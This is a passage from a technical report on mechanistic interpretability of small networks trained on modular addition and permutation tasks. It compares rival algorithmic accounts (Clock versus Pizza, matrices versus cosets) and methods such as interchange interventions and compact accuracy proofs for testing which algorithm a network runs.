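To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers, using many learning rates and weight decay strengths. In all of these models, the inputs to most first-layer neurons fitted the pattern mentioned earlier, one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves left most models with perfect accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

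The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, *n*. A calculation with randomly chosen frequencies suggests why so few are enough. With about ln *n* frequencies, the right answer has a 50% chance of scoring higher than every wrong one by a reasonable margin. For a modulus of 113, this is 4.7 frequencies, close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' model. The match is suggestive at best, because requiring a 90% chance raises the figure to 6.3. The calculation also relies on approximations, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which settings describe real networks.

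They also found evidence about why transformers use so few frequencies. In one-layer MLPs that read each number as a separate input, the number of frequencies was about half the modulus. Adding learned embeddings reduced it to a handful. This supports the earlier suggestion that neurons benefit from sharing a few strong frequencies when they all read the same embeddings. But adding a second layer had a similar effect, and McCracken and colleagues write that they don't know the cause.

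They allow that Clocks and Pizzas can differ in their details, and compare the two to programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently. On this view, finding a Pizza isn't evidence against a common algorithm.

However, the common description is broad. McCracken and colleagues prove that every first-layer neuron whose input is a wave of the kind they describe is active on an approximate coset, and they remark that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the neurons compute waves, but they add little evidence for anything specific to the Chinese remainder theorem. The best evidence for a specific link to the Chinese remainder theorem comes from 5,000 models that added modulo 66. These models tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so give exact residue classes, but they often learned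 only one such frequency, alongside others that fit no exact class.

### Disc, torus or circle?

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at all the neurons with the same frequency together, just before the ReLU. Each neuron's input has the form

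cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If the phases φ and φ′ are equal in each neuron, the inputs depend only on the sum of the two vectors, so the pairs (*a*, *b*) fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the positions of *a* and *b* separate, so the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four coordinates. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle, where all pairs with the same sum share one point.

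The published transformer described earlier, whose neuron inputs filled a disc, was Zhong and colleagues' Model B. Model A's neuron inputs also filled a disc. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, four principal components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

The researchers trained 703 one-layer networks (703 of each of four kinds, according to their appendix) to compare the phases across many random starts. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most. The distributions of these pairs for constant and ordinary attention differed by about 0.03 on a standard statistical measure, while both differed from the side-by-side MLP's by 0.17 to 0.20. The researchers also used a method that counts holes in a cloud of points to distinguish discs, which have none, from circles, which have one. In models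 with up to three layers, both kinds of attention mostly gave discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

This is strong evidence against a pure Clock in which attention does all the multiplying before the MLP, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the gradient test on every combination of two inputs and an answer, the two kinds differed by 0.775 on the same type of measure, which they call a very strong difference. Some models overlapped, so the test can't classify every model. They also note in their appendix that some neurons in the models with ordinary attention contain an extra wave in a + b, so attention does part of the multiplying.

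The shape of the disc also doesn't explain Model B's behaviour with a single circle. Pairs of nearly opposite numbers lie close to the centre of the disc, so we would expect the model to have trouble with them, but its accuracy did not depend on a − b. The explanation may be the variance outside the disc, which is under 1%, or how the model processes very short vectors. Overall, the models with ordinary attention seem to work mostly like Pizzas, with some use of products formed in the attention layer.

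### Matrices or cosets?

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task with five and six objects and concluded that the networks use cosets.

Three objects are enough to explain both accounts. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, each of the six permutations of the labels corresponds to a symmetry of the triangle. The three that swap two corners are reflections, and the other three are rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place. Let *y* swap 2 and 3, and let *x* swap 1 and 2. Doing *y* first and then *x* sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which is a rotation by 120°.

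In the matrix account, *x* and *y* become 2 × 2 matrices for these two reflections, and their product is the matrix of the rotation. Multiplying that product by the inverse of the right answer's matrix gives the identity matrix, whose diagonal adds up to 2, so the right answer scores 2. Each of the other two rotations scores −1, and each reflection scores 0.

In the coset account, a neuron tests a simpler fact, such as whether the combined permutation sends 1 to 2. The permutations that do this form a coset. The result depends only on where *y* sends 1 and which object *x* sends to 2. If these are the same object, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays inactive. Otherwise, it may become active and lower the scores of permutations that send 1 to 2. Several such facts together identify one permutation, much as several remainders together identify one number.

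Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that fits both accounts, in which the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For permutations of three objects, these vectors can be the corners of an equilateral triangle, since every symmetry of the triangle moves corners to corners.

For each ordered pair of corners (*i*, *j*), the network has a neuron that tests whether the combined permutation sends *i* to *j*. Projecting the corners onto a fixed line gives each corner a number. The neuron's input is the number of the corner that *x* sends to *j*, minus the number of the corner that *y* sends *i* to. This difference is zero whenever the combined permutation sends *i* to *j*.

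Suppose that the projections of corners 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and −1. For our *x* and *y*, three of the nine neurons are active. One tests for the move 2 → 1 and has strength 1, one tests for 2 → 2 and has strength 2, and one tests for 3 → 2 and has strength 1. Each active neuron subtracts its strength from the score of every permutation that makes its move and adds half its strength to every other permutation's score.

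| Possible answer | Score from matrices alone | Score from Wu and colleagues' neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| Leave everything in place | −1 | −1 |
| 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 |

The neurons' weights come from the two matrices, although the neurons never explicitly multiply them. Each neuron also works with cosets, because its input weight for *y* depends only on where *y* sends one corner, and similarly for *x*.

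Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions, so that they are combinations of the entries of one basic type of matrix and are also constant on cosets. Neither description is enough alone. A weight of 1 for permutations that send 1 to 2 and 0 for all others is constant on cosets, but it contains a constant part that the triangle's matrices can't produce. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is a combination of its entries, but it isn't constant on these cosets.

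The combined account also explains why networks trained on permutations of five objects learn one basic type of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common type and ten for the rare type. With one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, the common type needs 25 neurons and the rare type needs 100.

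They say they understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained on five objects, although all 100 fit both earlier descriptions. They therefore don't claim to have settled the dispute for every network. In many of the networks they don't understand, different neurons projected the vectors onto different lines, or some pairs had no neuron. Their method for formally guaranteeing accuracy, covered later, also worked for only about half of the networks.

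They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal tests on a model they knew could not follow the coset account, and the effects were still in the same direction. Passing those tests is therefore only weak evidence for cosets, even though the tests change the model and measure the effect.

### Choosing the level of description

Whether two networks run the same algorithm can depend on the level at which we describe them. For modular addition, there are at least four such levels.

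| Level | What we compare | Clock and Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The answers | The same, and a memorised table also matches |
| General method | Whether a few waves each support the right answer | The same |
| Steps | How the model combines *a* and *b*, and what it computes on the way | Different |
| Weights | Which frequencies and neurons the model uses | Different, as are two Clocks trained from different random starts |

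McCracken and colleagues compare networks at the second level and Zhong and colleagues compare them at the third, so their conclusions can both be right. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contradict Zhong and colleagues, because they also make a claim about the third level, which is what the MLP receives. Evidence that all the models use waves can't resolve that disagreement.

This report defines an algorithm by its intermediate quantities, so the question belongs at the third level. Clock and Pizza are different algorithms under this definition, whether or not any trained network follows either one exactly.

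The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system: what problem it solves, how it solves it, and how the hardware carries this out. McCracken and colleagues place their procedure at the first level, even though they call it an algorithm. But at that level, any two networks that add correctly count as the same.

Chughtai and colleagues similarly distinguish strong universality, in which networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow the same principles but vary in the details. Their evidence supports only the weak form, because networks with different random starts learned different types of matrix. Calling a mechanism "universal" is therefore ambiguous unless the form is specified.

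Whether researchers choose the level before or after seeing the results also matters. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use exact residue classes whenever the modulus has suitable factors. After finding that many of the frequencies fit no exact class, they widened the definition to include approximate ones. Revising a hypothesis this way is normal, but the wider version rules out fewer results, so it needs new predictions that could fail.

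Clock and Pizza can be told apart by how the right answer's score changes with the inputs. At a single frequency in a model that adds modulo 59, the score when the two inputs are as close to opposite as possible should be only 2.7% of the score when they are equal if the model is a Pizza, and 100% if it is a Clock. A percentage in between would suggest a mixture, and would describe the model better than either label.

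## What would show that a model runs a stated algorithm?

The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers, so showing that a model runs one of them requires a test that the other would fail. Researchers use four main kinds of test, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers | Procedures that would make other mistakes | Any procedure with the same answers, right and wrong |
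| Swap an intermediate quantity between two inputs and predict the new answer | Models that don't use that quantity, if the way of locating it is simple enough | Sometimes several algorithms at once |
| Replace part of the network by the stated formula | Explanations that leave out something the part contributes | A formula fitted to the part without explaining it |
| Prove a bound on accuracy from the explanation | Explanations with large gaps anywhere in the stated range | A check of every input, which needs no explanation |

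### Predicting mistakes

A model's mistakes can sometimes distinguish between procedures that would give the same correct answers. Suppose a model trained to add modulo 113 is often off by 8. This would fit a rotation procedure that relies too heavily on the wave with k = 14, which nearly repeats every 8 steps. A procedure that added decimal digits and dropped a carry would be off by 10. The Collatz models' doubled answers are evidence of this kind, because halving one time too few would produce them.

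Predicting a model's mistakes still leaves open how it computes its answers, as it did for the Collatz models. A model that is always right makes no mistakes to predict unless we damage it first. Zhong and colleagues damaged a model by keeping only one circle in its embeddings, and it failed at the values of *a* − *b* where the Pizza algorithm should fail.

### Swapping an intermediate quantity

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) gives a general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network has far more variables than the algorithm, such as the outputs of its neurons, so we match each variable of the algorithm to a group of network variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always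 has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network.

For example, this algorithm computes (*a* + *b*) modulo 6 in two steps:

1. Compute P = (a + b) mod 2 and Q = (a + b) mod 3.
2. Output (3P + 4Q) mod 6.

The second step works because 3P + 4Q leaves remainder P on division by 2 and remainder Q on division by 3. We can also work out what the algorithm would do if we changed P or Q halfway through.

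| Input | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 + 3, with P from 3 + 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 + 3, with Q from 3 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are predictions for activation patching. If a group of neurons seems to hold P, patching its values from a run on 3 + 1 into a run on 2 + 3 should make the network answer 2. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

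A quantity is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map to the internal vector, swap some of the new coordinates, and reverse the map. They usually train the map until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts.

### When the map does the work

This training can make the test meaningless if the map is too flexible. Suppose a network computes s = (a + b) mod 6 directly and stores it as the vector (s, 0). Its last layer reads only the first entry and outputs the nearest whole number. The network never separates P from Q.

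We can nevertheless choose an invertible map of the plane that sends each (*s*, 0) to (*s* mod 2, *s* mod 3). For 2 + 3, it turns (5, 0) into (1, 2). If we replace the first coordinate with the 0 that the map gives for 3 + 1, we get (0, 2). Reversing the map gives (2, 0), so the network answers 2, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The network passes on every other swap too, because the map, rather than the network, computes the remainders.

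Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this objection. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same internal vector at any layer.
- At every layer, some internal vector leads to each possible answer.
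- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

(The example above breaks the second assumption, since 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 give the same vector. It works anyway because this algorithm needs only the sum.)

Their experiments suggest that the last assumption matters little in practice. They used language models with random weights on a task in which the model must work out who receives something. For example, the answer after "Juana and Kristi found a mango" and "Kristi gave it to" is Juana. The random models can't do this, yet trained non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation.

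Sutter and colleagues themselves raise the obvious reply, which is to restrict the maps. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the example above, swapping one coordinate after a rotation makes the network output a weighted average of the two stored numbers. For 5 and 4, that average is between 4 and 5, so the network can't answer 2 and fails the test, as it should. In the largest language model Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was trained, and their accuracy improved roughly as the model learned the task.

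But a linear map can also miss a quantity that the model uses. When the remainders modulo 4 form a square, as in the earlier PCA example, no single direction separates even from odd numbers. Linear maps may also overstate how well an algorithm matches the network, since their accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose the maps case by case, and they offer no general rule for balancing a map's complexity against its accuracy.

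Testing the map on new inputs helps. The non-linear map did badly when the test sentences contained only names absent from its training data. In arithmetic, though, we have to choose the new inputs carefully. For the network that stores *s*, new pairs of numbers wouldn't expose the false match, because the map's training data already includes all six sums. We would have to hold out every pair with a particular sum. A stricter option is to take the map's form, such as a sine and cosine of a stated frequency, from the algorithm before looking at the network, and then fit only the directions in which the network stores them.

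### How many explanations pass?

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. These procedures compute different intermediate quantities, so a network that runs one needn't contain those of the other.

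The network was small enough to search extensively. Méloux and colleagues first tried to match groups of neurons to the intermediate quantities of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then searched for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent ways to label the neurons in each as logic gates. That gives about 45,500 more explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

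As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

The XOR result may overstate the problem for the arithmetic models. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas Nanda and colleagues' addition model has 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers. The number of explanations also fell when one network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. But with harder data, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 parts that work on their own in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

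They point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Showing that a model runs one particular algorithm, however, requires ruling out the alternatives. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. It is more informative to run the same test on a rival explanation and report both results, much as Wu and colleagues did when they repeated the coset tests on a model that couldn't follow the coset account.

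### Replacing part of the network

A swap checks only the quantities we chose to swap. If we instead replace part of the network with a formula, the answers should get worse whenever the formula leaves out something important. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in their addition model with polynomials, and the model passed this test.

However, the researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each neuron, and enough coefficients could reproduce almost any neuron. A stricter test fixes the coefficients in advance, using the rotation formulas. The trained model came close to those coefficients, and keeping only the exact waves in *a* + *b* did not make it worse. The MLP's output therefore passes a fairly strict test, but this doesn't explain how hundreds of ReLU neurons produce those waves together.

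### Proving a bound on accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turn explanations into mathematical guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head weights a number about 3.4 times as heavily as a number one lower, then copies what it reads.

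Here a proof is a calculation on the model's weights that gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. A good explanation should make a much shorter calculation possible.

For example, the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that the model gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For 12, 50, 31, 20, they only need to check sequences made from 50, 20 and 12, from 50, 20 and 31, or from just 50 and 20. Many of the 16.8 million inputs share these simpler sequences. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case.

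| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number read | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last guarantee is loose but still informative, since a model that always answered 63 would be right only 6% of the time. The same kind of proof guaranteed only 34.9% without a technique for combining two sources of error more carefully. The guarantees also tended to be better for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long, so proof length and accuracy together can measure how good an explanation is.

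However, a poor guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, each simplification introduced a small error. These errors don't build up in the real model, but they had no short argument to show this. They therefore had to assume the worst combination of errors in their proof, which made the guarantee useless. They consider this the main obstacle to using the method more widely.

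### Explaining the MLP as an area calculation

Those models had no MLP, the hardest part of an addition model to explain. Earlier studies of modular addition established what the MLP does by running it on every pair of inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter explanation for transformers with constant attention that add modulo 59.

Each neuron mostly handles one frequency *w*. If its input wave has phase φ, its output wave has phase 2φ. Apart from factors for its weights and for *a* − *b*, it adds this to the score of a possible answer *c*:

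ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ).

The phases of the neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. The phase gives the position and height of a neuron's rectangle, and its weights give the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)).

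The right side is the wave that the output needs. No single neuron has to compute it, because the errors of many neurons largely cancel.

Yip and colleagues also use the area picture to prove a limit on the error. After setting aside a part of the ReLU that integrates to zero, they show that the slope of the curve is never more than 2. This limits the gap between the curve and the rectangles for any *a*, *b* and *c*, without the need to run the MLP on every pair. For the four frequencies in their main model, the proved upper limits on the relative error range from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. These figures concern the MLP's approximation of the integral, so they don't guarantee that the whole model answers correctly. The proved limits are loose because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, which the proof can't yet take into account.

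Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Together, these 100 models had 358 main frequencies, and the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies.

They also found that fitting a formula to the output would have been misleading for the main model. Its MLP works like a Pizza, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the model's scores and the Pizza formula only 86%. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave plays the same role as the helper circles in Zhong and colleagues' Model A and makes the overall scores look more like a Clock's.

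*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge mechanistic explanations because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. One example is Wu and colleagues' guarantees for networks that combine permutations, which were harder to obtain than a fit to either earlier description.

### Testing the claim about pseudo-random numbers

Tao and colleagues claim that their models predict pseudo-random numbers using remainders. So far, this claim has passed the first test for the low digits and nearly passed the second.

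The account correctly predicts when the model starts to get each low bit right, but not which wrong values the higher bits will take, so it predicts only part of each wrong answer.

For the second test, the selective damage from removing attention heads is good evidence that the model uses remainders. But the researchers swapped only the estimate of the modulus between inputs, and swapping a single remainder would be a stricter test.

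The model for unseen moduli could be tested this way with modulus 2352, which is 16 × 3 × 49. The test would use two full-period sequences with the same *a* and *c*, the second with a seed 1960 higher. Every number in the second sequence is then 1960 higher than its counterpart, modulo 2352, so the two sequences differ by 1 modulo 3 and by 8 modulo 16, and they agree modulo 49. An experimenter would then copy the output of the head that groups numbers modulo 3 from the second run into the first. If later layers get the remainder modulo 3 from this head and combine it with the others, the prediction should rise by 784, modulo 2352, because 784 leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 3 and 0 modulo both 16 and 49. Neither sequence continues with the resulting number, so that prediction would be hard to explain any other way. A failure would be less informative, because the embeddings also group numbers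 modulo 3 and later layers might read the remainder from there.

The third and fourth tests need a formula for the higher digits, which the account doesn't include. Starting with the low digits would be more realistic. With modulus 2048, the lowest five bits follow a smaller generator with modulus 32, which has only 4,096 full-period combinations of multiplier, increment and seed. A proof that the model always copies these bits correctly would still have to bound the interference from the other six bits.
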